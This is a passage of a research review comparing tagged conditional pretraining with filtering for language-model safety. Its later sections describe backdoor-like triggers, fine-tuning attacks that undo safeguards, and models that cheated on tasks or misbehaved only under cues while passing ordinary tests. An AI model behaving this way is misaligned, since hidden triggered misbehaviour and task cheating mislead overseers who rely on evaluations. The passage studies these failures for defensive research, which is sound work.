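If q is the same in every run, the start time determines the amount of synthetic text. If the 20% start does best, the reason could therefore be the timing or the amount, which is 80% of the maximum. For example, too much synthetic text could plausibly make a model worse at recognising harmful requests in their natural form. The amount of safe-only text also changes with the start time.

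The reply hardly applies to SafeBeam, where the model with the most tagged text was always the safest except under the suffix attack. This is what we would expect if the amount of tagged text explained the difference in safety.

Raising q for later starts would keep the amount of intervention data from varying with the timing. To match the 0% model's total, the 20% model would need 1.25 times the share of intervention data in its mixture, and the 60% model would need 2.5 times. The higher concentration in the later phases might have effects of its own.

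*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind on a subject unrelated to safety. Small models saw a fixed amount of text about music once, split between pretraining and a later stage, and then trained on chemistry. Moving more of the music text into pretraining made the models worse at predicting such text right after the later stage, but better at it after the chemistry training. According to the paper, the best split puts some of the music text in each stage.

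So earlier exposure can make learning more durable even when the amount stays fixed, which makes it more plausible that timing affects safety training. But Feng and colleagues measured how well models predicted text and used no feedback tokens. They also mixed the music throughout pretraining, so their result supports including some of the data before the final stage but doesn't show when in pretraining to start.

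*Alignment Pretraining* found that synthetic documents about how AI systems behave had a larger effect on base models when added near the end of training than when spread throughout. After post-training, it was less clear which timing worked better. Models trained with the documents throughout showed 13.2 per cent misaligned behaviour, compared with 15.2 per cent for models that received them only in the last 1 per cent of base-model training. This two-percentage-point difference is a small benefit for starting from the beginning, but documents that describe good conduct may need less repetition than tags used to rank thousands of possible continuations.

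### What can be credited to the tags

The comparison of probes is the cleanest evidence about the tags, because Sam and colleagues show results with and without tags for the same start times. But the tagged models may also have trained on raw harmful pages, since the paper describes introducing "metadata-annotated unsafe data". The same uncertainty applies to SafeLM.

The ordinary-sampling results are harder to attribute because the graphs of attack success don't show whether the models were tagged. If they were untagged, the results concern only the timing of rewriting and refusals. If they were tagged, the tags were one of several interventions that began at the same point in training.

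SafeBeam does need the tag, so its results are more informative. The 100% model can't serve as a baseline for timing because it never trained on the tag in pretraining, so SafeBeam would have had little information to use. Among the others, the 0% model trained longest on the tags, but it also trained longest on the rewritten pages and refusals, which could have lowered its attack success rate even without the tags.

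Separating these effects would require training models that all receive the rewritten pages and refusals from the start and differ only in when the tags begin. Each model would also have to see the same number of tagged pages, so models whose tags begin later would need tags on a larger share of the remaining pages. Inserting more tags into each page would be a poor substitute, because Maini and colleagues found that tagging 5 per cent of positions gave a lower attack success rate than tagging 3 or 10 per cent.

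## Do the gains hold in larger models, and what does labelling cost?

Labels that mark toxic text have worked in an 8.3-billion-parameter model, 67 times the size of Korbak and colleagues' models. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) found that the reduction in toxicity grew with model size, provided that they prompted the models for non-toxic text. But they didn't fine-tune their models, so it is unclear how much of the gain would remain in a finished assistant. Among the experiments compared below that gave every model the same post-training, the largest used 3-billion-parameter models and written reflections instead of feedback tokens. Labelling is a smaller obstacle, because a small scorer can rate the data for a large model with less than a thousandth of the compute that training takes.

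### Toxicity labels at three sizes

Prabhumoye and colleagues at Nvidia cut their training text into samples of 2,000 tokens and used Perspective API, a commercial classifier, to rate the toxicity of each. They tried two kinds of label, and instructions in ordinary words worked better than scores. The instructions were phrases such as "This is a non-toxic post", with a matching phrase for toxic samples. The scores were "toxicity: 0.1" for samples rated below 0.1 and "toxicity: 0.5" for samples rated 0.5 or higher.

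They labelled 90 per cent of the samples at each end of the scale and none in between. About 31 per cent of all samples had a non-toxic label, fewer than 4 per cent had a toxic one, and 65 per cent had none. A toxic label was therefore a much stronger sign of abuse than Korbak and colleagues' "bad" token, which preceded 95 per cent of sentences.

The main measure was the one used for Quark, the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. The models in this table each trained on about 300 billion tokens:

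| Prompts with a toxic continuation | 357M parameters | 1.3B parameters | 8.3B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | 35% | 37% | 35% |
| Toxic samples replaced by non-toxic ones | 30% | 31% | 28% |
| Labelled data, no label in the prompt | 33% | 34% | 30% |
| Labelled data, "non-toxic" label in the prompt | 14% | 14% | 11% |

With the label in the prompt, the reductions were 59.7, 63.5 and 69.5 per cent, from the smallest model size to the largest. The abstract's figure of about 61 per cent is an average over the two smaller sizes. Scores on five standard language tests stayed within 1.3 per cent of the standard models' scores, so the labels did little harm to general ability.

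Without the label in the prompt, toxicity fell by only 5 to 13 per cent, a smaller reduction at every model size than from replacing the toxic samples. The models learned to tell toxic from non-toxic text, but the labels hardly changed what they wrote by default. As with SafeBeam, the safeguard depends on whoever runs the model, and anyone who downloads it could just as easily add the toxic label.

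The increase in gains with model size is harder to interpret, because Prabhumoye and colleagues don't report how the standard models perform with the same phrase in the prompt. A model trained on unmarked text also learns what "non-toxic" means, and a larger one probably follows the phrase more reliably. Some of the improvement at 8.3 billion parameters could therefore come from ordinary prompting.

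In another experiment, they labelled only 11 per cent of the eligible non-toxic samples instead of 90 per cent, which gives a rough idea of how much the labels contributed. The reduction fell from 60 to 27 per cent at 357 million parameters, so training on the labels mattered there, but only from 63 to 51 per cent at 1.3 billion. The larger model may have learned the label from fewer examples or relied more on the phrase's everyday meaning.

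The paper takes its fine-tuning figures from another team, which had generated non-toxic text with a language model and fine-tuned on it. At 357 million parameters, this reduced the toxicity measure by 38 per cent. The labelled model's reduction was 60 per cent with the label in the prompt, but about 5 per cent without it. Prabhumoye and colleagues warn that Perspective API changes over time, so scores from different papers may not match. The comparison shows that a labelled model can reach low toxicity when the prompt includes the label, but not that labelling beats fine-tuning under equal conditions.

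### Labels that give only the source

A label can affect toxicity even if nobody has rated the text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the address of the source website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90 per cent of training. The model received the address as input but wasn't trained to predict it. They left out the addresses for the last 10 per cent so that the finished model would also work without them.

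This method, called MeCo, was mainly meant to make training more efficient. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with MeCo on 160 billion tokens matched the average test score of a standard model trained on 240 billion. Scores also improved at 0.6, 3 and 8 billion parameters, although Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once and describe the trend with size as noisy.

They measured toxicity with the unprompted test of Korbak and colleagues. Starting each text with Wikipedia's address lowered the toxicity score several-fold compared with standard unprompted generation. The address also helped the model with standard pretraining, though less. The Nvidia experiments lacked this control, and the result suggests that part of a label's effect there may also come from associations that ordinary pretraining gives the label's words. The rest of the address's effect does seem to come from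 labelled training, and it lasted through a final stage of training on unlabelled text.

Gao and colleagues also found that a model that had an address in front of every document throughout training did much worse when the prompt had none. It scored 28.8 per cent on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 42.7 per cent for the standard model. Developers who use feedback tokens face the same risk, which is a reason to leave some text unmarked, as both Korbak and colleagues and Prabhumoye and colleagues did.

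It is less certain that labels make training more efficient. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared several kinds of label in models of 1.5 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Only full web addresses sped up training. When the test prompts included five worked examples, the model trained with addresses matched the standard model's final score after 60 billion tokens, but with no examples it had no clear advantage. Labels for topic and format still helped to steer the output.

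In Fan and colleagues' study, the labels most like feedback tokens were quality scores from 0 to 5, which rate how educational a page is. These brought no benefit. The average test score was 46.6 with quality scores and 46.7 without, and it rose only to 47.0 when the prompt asked for the highest quality. Adding the scores to web addresses cancelled the addresses' advantage. Cui and colleagues, by contrast, found that quality labels clearly raised test scores. The results may differ because Fan and colleagues used educational pages that were already of high quality, which left less for the scores to distinguish. They also couldn't reproduce MeCo's improvement, perhaps because they used different data, models and test software. Developers therefore can't count on safety labels to speed up learning enough to cover the cost of labelling.

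### Reflections and the same post-training

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, published in August 2026, comes closer to the decisive comparison described at the start, because it gives differently pretrained base models identical post-training. The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion. Instead of feedback tokens, they inserted short first-person comments, called reflections, written by another language model according to a constitution, a document setting out the values the assistant should have.

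They added reflections to about 10 per cent of the documents, half of them harmful by volume and half harmless. Each reflection appears at a random point and responds only to the text before it. Let x₁ be that text, x₂ the rest of the document, r the reflection and a a special token that marks the assistant's voice. The model trains to maximise

L = log p(x₁) + log p(r | x₁, a) + log p(x₂ | x₁, a, r)

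x₁ has no label in front of it, unlike text marked with feedback tokens, so the model trains on an insult in x₁ exactly as in standard pretraining. It also learns how the assistant should comment on the insult. On the bakery page, for instance, the reflection might be "I wouldn't call anyone worthless, whatever I thought of the bread." The developers then rely on post-training to connect the assistant with the voice in the reflections, rather than using a "good" token to ask for acceptable text.

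This difference makes it risky to apply the results to feedback tokens. In tests at the smaller size, third-person reflections and neutral summaries did little better than standard pretraining at teaching the constitution. The first-person voice, which a "good" or "bad" token lacks, was evidently important.

The design does solve a problem in the earlier studies of timing. One model received the reflections throughout pretraining, while another received the same reflections only in the final stage. Both models trained to predict the same tokens, so the early model didn't get more feedback. The late model read the annotated documents a second time, as context for the reflections, but didn't train on the documents again.

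The early model followed the constitution better. It also chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, such as whether to hide fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug. Its advantage over the late model was larger in the larger run:

| Advantage of early over late reflections | 1.7B parameters, 100B tokens | 3B parameters, 500B tokens |
|---|---|---|
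| Avoiding the risky option in dilemmas | about 4 points | 19 points |
| Harder questions about the constitution | about 7 points | 14 points |
| Resisting harmful requests | none | none |

This is the best evidence so far that the timing of an intervention can matter when its amount stays the same. It is also encouraging for larger models, but two sizes don't establish a trend. The larger run used more parameters and five times as much text, so we can't tell which of the two increased the advantage, and the researchers used a single random seed. Because models this small often hedge or refuse when they answer freely, the researchers measured which of two written answers the model assigned the higher probability. This doesn't directly measure how a model behaves in a real task.

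Every model trained with reflections resisted jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, better than the models trained without reflections. Introducing the reflections late worked as well as introducing them early, or slightly better. This agrees with part of what Sam and colleagues found under ordinary sampling, where starting their interventions from the first token was not the safest choice.

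The results also depended heavily on post-training, which pretraining with reflections complemented but did not replace. The standard version used 300,000 conversations with answers written to match the constitution and the reflections. When the researchers used the original answers to the same prompts instead, the early model showed no advantage in the dilemmas.

Further training on chemistry texts made all the models less safe. The success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent, and early reflections gave no clear protection. The early models still did better on the dilemmas and the constitution. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples, equal to 5 per cent of the chemistry data, brought the success rate back to about 2 per cent for every model, including the one with standard pretraining. For this kind of harmless fine-tuning, that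 small addition protected the models more than any of the changes to pretraining did.

### The evidence by size

| Parameters | Tokens | Form of feedback | Post-hoc comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 3.3B | "Good" and "bad" tokens (Korbak and colleagues) | Same objectives for the last half or tenth of training | Toxicity score nearly 13 times lower than with standard pretraining |
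| 357M and 1.3B | 192B or 300B | Written toxicity labels (Prabhumoye and colleagues) | Figures from another paper | Toxicity measure 59 to 64% lower with the label in the prompt |
| 0.6B to 8B | 160B; 80B for the largest | Web addresses (Gao and colleagues) | None in the toxicity test | Toxicity several-fold lower from Wikipedia's address |
| 1.5B | 100B | Addresses, quality scores, topics (Fan and colleagues) | None | Only addresses sped up training |
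| 1.7B | 600B | Harm tags with rewritten data (Maini and colleagues) | Safety tuning after standard pretraining | 8.4% attack success after mathematics, compared with 38.8% |
| 1.7B and 3B | 100B and 500B | Reflections (*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*) | Same post-training for all; late reflections | Early advantage in dilemmas grew from 4 to 19 points |
| 8.3B | 300B | Written toxicity labels (Prabhumoye and colleagues) | None | Toxicity measure 69.5% lower with the label in the prompt |

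None of these experiments properly compares feedback tokens with alignment after pretraining in a model of more than 1.7 billion parameters. The toxicity results give no sign that the benefit shrinks as base models grow, but in practice post-training grows too. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* notes that some developers now use about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Its own post-training used only supervised examples, and it leaves open whether the effect of the reflections would survive reinforcement learning on that scale.

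### What frontier developers disclose

Google appears to use something of this kind in its largest models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) lists "conditional pre-training" among the safety measures, between dataset filtering and supervised fine-tuning. The term also appears in the technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, and in the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025). Gemini 3.1 Pro presumably uses it too, since the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* describes the model as based on Gemini 3 Pro.

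None of these documents explains what "conditional pretraining" means. The technical report has a paragraph each on other safety measures (filtering, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning), but none on conditional pretraining. It could involve toxicity tokens, source labels like MeCo's or something else. The reports also give no results for a model trained without it. According to Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro did 10.4 percentage points better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on an automated test of text safety, but both models' cards list conditional pretraining, so its presence alone can't explain the difference.

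Other developers describe removing harmful text and correcting the model afterwards. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of smaller Google models, mentions safety filtering of the pretraining data, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The safety work in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) consisted of filtering and training a second copy of the base model on safety data, which the developers then used as one of two teachers for the final model. The Gemini documents show that a leading developer considers conditional pretraining worth using, but they provide no measurement that would let outsiders judge it.

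### The cost of scoring the data

A simple rule gives the approximate cost of labelling. When a language model processes a token, it performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also requires a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much arithmetic. Training a model of N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. A scorer of n parameters only has to read the text once, which takes about 2nD. The cost of scoring as a share of the cost of training is

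2nD / 6ND = n / 3N

The amount of text cancels out, so only the relative size of the two models matters. Some illustrative sizes:

| Scorer | Model in training | Scoring cost as a share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 124M | 124M | 33% |
| 0.6B | 1.7B | 12% |
| 7B | 1.7B | 137% |
| 124M | 70B | 0.06% |

Labelling therefore adds a large share of compute mainly when the model being trained is a small research model. Having a 7-billion-parameter model rate every page for a 1.7-billion-parameter model would take more compute than the training itself. Maini and colleagues avoided this by using classifiers that need less compute.

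The rule measures arithmetic, not money, and assumes that the scorer and the model divide text into about the same number of tokens. Running two scorers, as Maini and colleagues did, requires the compute for both. A developer who trains five models on the same corpus needs to label it only once, which lowers labelling's share of the total compute. Scoring only a fraction of the text would also take less compute, but only about 4 per cent of the Nvidia samples reached the toxic threshold, and finding nearly all of them meant scoring the whole corpus. Using web addresses as labels requires no scorer, because they usually come with the data.

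For a large model, processing the labels can take more compute than scoring the text. If sentences average 25 tokens, a feedback token before every sentence makes the training text 4 per cent longer. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the table, processing those extra tokens takes nearly 70 times as much compute as running the scorer. Labelling longer passages adds fewer tokens. Prabhumoye and colleagues set aside 48 of every 2,048 positions for their labels, or about 2.3 per cent. Harm tags at every twentieth position in unsafe text would add only about 0.3 per cent if 5.5 per cent of the text were unsafe, the share that *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found in its web data.

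Reflections add only about 0.55 per cent more text, but a language model has to generate them. The researchers used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. The annotated documents contain about 55 billion tokens. Because the insertion points are random, Qwen processes about half of these tokens, then generates 2.7 billion more. By the rule above, this takes about 2 per cent of the compute for training the 3-billion-parameter model. Qwen also needs its instructions and the constitution for each of the 51.4 million documents. If these took 2,000 tokens and Qwen processed them afresh every time, the total would be about 9 per cent.

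These sums cover labelling the data once. Revising the labels later costs far more, because the developer also has to repeat the pretraining.

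## Is it safer to tag undesirable text or to remove it?

Whether tagging or removal is safer depends on what a model would learn from the text and who controls the finished model. Keeping some abusive text seems to make a model easier to correct, at least while the developer runs it. Removing dangerous technical knowledge gives more lasting protection, which matters most when anyone can download the model. A model trained on tagged text may also behave well by default but badly in contexts that resemble its bad training text, and ordinary tests can miss this.

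### Who controls the tokens?

A company that hosts a model on its own servers controls what goes in front of each prompt. It can insert "good", set the probability of "bad" to zero and delete any feedback token a user types. Users can then get undesirable text only by writing a prompt in ordinary language that outweighs the "good" token. The company can also screen prompts and replies with separate classifiers.

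Anyone who downloads the model can put "bad" in front of a prompt, so the tag gives them an easy way to trigger the behaviour the developer wanted to avoid. Deleting the token before release would remove only that trigger, and a short round of fine-tuning might well bring the behaviour back. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report that attackers could consistently undo earlier safeguards for downloadable models within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Those safeguards were mostly applied after pretraining, so the figure doesn't measure how much fine-tuning a tag would withstand, but tagging shares their main weakness because the model still learns the unwanted material.

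### The case for keeping toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that a model trained on more toxic text is easier to make polite. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of five percentage points, and the total training text from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each mixture.

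Their argument rests on how networks store concepts. A network represents a concept roughly as a direction in its activations, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. If toxicity is rare in the data, its direction may overlap heavily with those of commoner concepts, and pushing the model away from toxicity then damages them too. In a toy network with twelve features and four dimensions, more data about a rare feature made it less entangled. In Olmo-1B, linear probes detected toxic text slightly better when pretraining had included 4chan. The average gain was only about one percentage point, but more parts of the network became especially good detectors.

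The researchers used those detectors to shift the activations of 30 attention heads, small components of the network, away from toxicity while the model wrote. They tested this steering on ToxiGen, a set of texts about minority groups, and on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of openings that tend to lead to toxic continuations. Perspective API scored the output from 0 to 100. The last column gives the average loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

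| Pretraining data and correction | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no correction | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Clean, preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| Written toxicity labels | 19.0 | 30.1 | 2.73 |
| 10% 4chan, no correction | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
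| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without correction, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, its ToxiGen score was less than half the clean model's, at almost the same loss. Preference training also worked much better on the 4chan model, while supervised fine-tuning gained only about two points. Steering worked best when about 10 per cent of the training data came from 4chan, and toxicity rose again with larger shares.

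The advantage is less consistent under stronger steering. The 4chan model with medium steering and the clean model with strong steering have similar losses, but the 4chan model is better only on ToxiGen. With strong steering, attacks using adversarial suffixes succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time against the 4chan model and 46 per cent against the clean one. The difference of 15 successes among 200 prompts could easily be chance.

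These results support keeping toxic text but provide little evidence about tagging it. The row for written labels shows results for the method of Prabhumoye and colleagues, which did well on ToxiGen but hardly helped on the other test. If the labelled model trained only on the clean text, it had few toxic examples to learn from. Li and colleagues list no model that received both 4chan posts and labels, so we can't tell whether labels would add any benefit when the training data includes toxic text.

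Other experiments also found drawbacks to filtering. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that removing toxic text made models less likely to write it but worse at recognising it, and the version of SafeLM trained only on safe data complied with more harmful requests than the version trained on raw data. But anyone who downloads the 4chan model can turn off steering, as they can with SafeBeam, and get the more toxic base model, so Li and colleagues' case is strongest for hosted models.

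### The case for removing dangerous knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. The weak filter did the same for most of training, but in the last 50 billion tokens it removed such a document only if a classifier also flagged it. Even the most elaborate filter increased training compute by less than 1 per cent.

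The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about harmless knowledge related to biological threats. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, they don't show the model the options together, and check which answer it assigns the highest probability. Random guessing would score 25 per cent on both versions.

| Filter | Multiple choice | Options not shown | Average on general tests |
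|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

In the harder version, both filtered models did about as well as guessing, and filtering caused little or no loss of general knowledge. The remaining multiple-choice score may partly reflect test-taking tricks.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers about the filtered subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with post-hoc safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly disabled circuit breaking, a post-hoc method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous subjects.

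Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.06 per cent of the pretraining data, and the researchers concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands. They expect getting good data to be harder than running more steps. The WMDP datasets and tests, which cover more than biology, cost over 200,000 dollars to make, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise.

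Filtering fails when the user supplies the information. The filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when given a passage that contained the answer. Circuit breaking helped here, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage in this weakness for hosted models, since a company could give trusted users a database of sensitive research and withhold it from everyone else. A "bad" token could not restrict access in the same way, because the knowledge in the tagged text stays in the model's parameters rather than in a separate database.

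### Why the answers differ for manners and knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues explain the contrast by distinguishing propensities from knowledge. A propensity is a tendency, such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Learning one requires no precise information, so a model can do it from a few examples even if its pretraining data contained very little of the behavior. Knowledge such as the steps of a laboratory procedure is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that never read those steps can't easily work them out.

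To test this, they attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues' project, one of which had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. After five training passes through 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the standard one. It was much more vulnerable to prompts that contained several such examples. The result fits their explanation, which they present as a hypothesis, but the biology and compliance experiments also differ in model size and filters.

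The main attraction of tagging is that a model can still use facts from text marked "bad". If the explanation is right, this becomes a fault when the facts are dangerous, such as how to make a virus spread faster. A scorer for dangerous content could tag the documents that contain such facts, and the tag might help the developer stop a reply in time, but it wouldn't keep the model from learning the facts. Neither team trained a tagged model on the biology documents, so this is an inference from how tagging works.

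Developers could use both methods, removing the small share of documents that teach dangerous procedures and tagging the much larger amount of abusive or merely unpleasant text.

### Can good test results hide bad behaviour?

Suppose a tagged model writes without a feedback token directly in front of the next sentence, as happens after the first sentence when the developers block both tokens. If u is the text so far and v the continuation, a model that has learned the marked data well should behave roughly like a mixture of its two modes:

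p(v | u) = p(good | u) · p(v | u, good) + p(bad | u) · p(v | u, bad)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model misbehaves 1 per cent of the time in "good" mode and 60 per cent in "bad" mode. If an ordinary question makes "bad" mode 2 per cent likely, the model misbehaves about 2 per cent of the time. If another context resembles the bad text it was trained on and makes "bad" mode 70 per cent likely, the rate is about 42 per cent. A test made of ordinary questions could therefore miss most of the problem.

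Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found this pattern in models without feedback tokens. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects too. After applying common remedies, they asked the models eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without context that resembled the bad training data.

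| Fine-tuning | Misaligned answers, plain questions | With a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code mixed with harmless chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1: the same mixture | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | about 0.1% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code requested for teaching | near zero | 7.1% |

For the two mixtures and the harmless chats, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as Python code, but the misbehaviour it triggered wasn't limited to code. The subject of a request could also be the cue. In one set of training recipes, a fifth were poisonous, and all the poisonous ones were for fish. After training on this set, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7 per cent of requests for ideas on a boring fishing trip, and to none of the requests about a boring road trip.

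The third row is the closest to post-hoc alignment, and its effect is small. The 0.41 per cent is about ten of 2,400 answers (three models each answered eight questions 100 times). Dubiński and colleagues also cite an Anthropic study in which more misaligned behaviour remained. The models in that study had learned to cheat on tasks. Later safety training removed the misaligned behaviour from chat tests, but up to 70 per cent remained in some tests where the models acted as agents. So post-hoc alignment can hide bad behaviour, just as tagging can.

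All of this evidence comes from fine-tuned models, so applying it to tagged pretraining is an inference. There is good reason to expect tagging to do better, because tagged pretraining data contain good and bad sentences on the same subjects, often on the same page, which makes the token a more reliable signal than the subject. In the recipe data, fish always appeared with poison, so the subject alone was a perfect signal of bad behaviour. But pretraining includes far more bad text than these experiments, in far more contexts, and in some of those contexts most of the text will still be bad.

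### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is a closer relative of feedback tokens, although developers apply it during fine-tuning. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, put an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour in front of each training example, then leave it out when they use the model. Training maximises

L = log p(answer | inoculation prompt, request)

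which has the same form as the terms that train a tagged model to write "bad" text after the "bad" token. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. With "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every example, the finished model answered in English and still often used capitals. With "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of insecure code, it learned to write such code but showed much less misbehaviour elsewhere.

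Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt works by making the bad answer less surprising. If a model gives a token a probability of 0.01, the loss on that token is about 4.6. If the prompt raises the probability to 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and training puts much less pressure on the model to change its general habits. This explains why a prompt that didn't mention the bad behaviour failed, as did a meaningless string of characters.

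A "bad" token can't work in quite this way in pretraining, because at first the token has no meaning and the model has no good behavior to preserve.

Inoculation often suppressed the unwanted behaviour in plain tests, but Dubiński and colleagues found that it could also create a trigger. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that led it to answer as Hitler when a question came with a certain formatting instruction. Without inoculation, it gave Hitler's name in 31 per cent of cases. Most of the models trained with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never gave his name by default, but nearly always did when the prompt was used again. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at substantial rates. For models trained with a different inoculation prompt, only very similar wording brought it back, so the result depends heavily on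 the inoculation prompt used.

The effect was weaker when a model trained on answers it had written itself, as in reinforcement learning. After GPT-4.1 trained on its own deliberately false answers, it gave misaligned replies to the exact inoculation prompt 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.6 per cent after training on another model's answers. Related and opposite prompts no longer had any effect. Training on written reasoning also reduced the problem. These findings may explain why Anthropic reported 75 to 90 per cent less emergent misalignment when it used inoculation in reinforcement learning.

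A company can't rely on keeping its "bad" token secret to stop users from reaching the behaviour behind it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), models trained to link harmful behaviour to a password misbehaved most with the correct password, but they also misbehaved with a wrong one or none. Screening prompts for suspicious words may not be enough either. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the internal state a prompt produced in the model predicted the return of the behaviour better than the prompt's wording did. That result is a correlation, from two behaviours in one family of models.

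### A special token as the boundary

A made-up token has no synonyms and no opposite, so it might be a cleaner boundary than a sentence. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, using a new token that stood for a quarantine mode. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of documents in which AI systems behave badly in that mode and behave well otherwise, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text. After general chat training, they fine-tuned the model to give dangerous advice with the token in the prompt, then tested it without the token.

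The model gave dangerous advice in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 49 per cent for a model that had the same prompts but no special token or such documents. Misbehaviour on other subjects fell from 41 to 17 per cent. But even without the special token, telling the model that it was in "sandbox mode" raised dangerous advice from 21 to 38 per cent, and "quarantine mode" raised it to 51 per cent. These phrases had no effect before the fine-tuning on dangerous advice.

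This experiment is closer to tagged pretraining than the others, because the model learned the token before any post-training. But the method failed in a 30-billion-parameter model, gave mixed results at 550 billion, and worked less well at 120 billion when the researchers increased the documents to 1.8 billion tokens. Ordinary inoculation prompting did as well or better in most of the fine-tuning tests.

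The leak may not occur with "good" and "bad" tokens. The documents described the quarantine token in ordinary English, so the model could connect it with words like "sandbox", while a feedback token in pretraining comes with no description. The model also learned the bad behaviour later, through fine-tuning, whereas a tagged model learns the token and the bad text together. Developers could check for leaks by testing a tagged model with the "good" token in contexts that usually preceded "bad" text.

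### When the scorer is wrong

Both tagging and removal depend on a scorer, which makes more mistakes on some kinds of text than on others. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) note that toxicity classifiers tend to give higher scores to harmless text that mentions certain groups, such as text containing the word "gay", and to text in African-American English. When they detoxified a 1.4-billion-parameter model, it became worse at predicting text by and about marginalised groups.

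Strict thresholds make this worse. Suppose 2 per cent of harmless text is in a minority dialect, and a strict scorer passes 5.5 per cent of harmless standard English but only 1 per cent of the harmless dialect text. The dialect's share of the harmless text that passes is then

0.02 · 0.01 / (0.02 · 0.01 + 0.98 · 0.055) ≈ 0.0037

or less than 0.4 per cent, a fifth of what it was. The pass rates are invented, but the calculation applies equally to filtered data and to text written after "good". The strictest filter that Welbl and colleagues tried kept only 22 per cent of the documents.

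If a filter removes text written in a dialect, the model hardly learns that dialect and may misunderstand people who use it. Tagging the text instead lets the model learn the dialect, but also teaches it to associate the dialect with "bad". When someone writes in the dialect, a model trained with harm tags might then rate harmless replies as unsafe and refuse more often. Developers can check for this by comparing refusal rates for the same requests in different dialects.

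The usual scores may not reveal such errors. Welbl and colleagues asked people to judge the output of their detoxified models. After strong detoxification, people often disagreed with the classifier's remaining toxic ratings. Past a certain point, a developer who keeps lowering the automatic score may mostly be removing harmless text.

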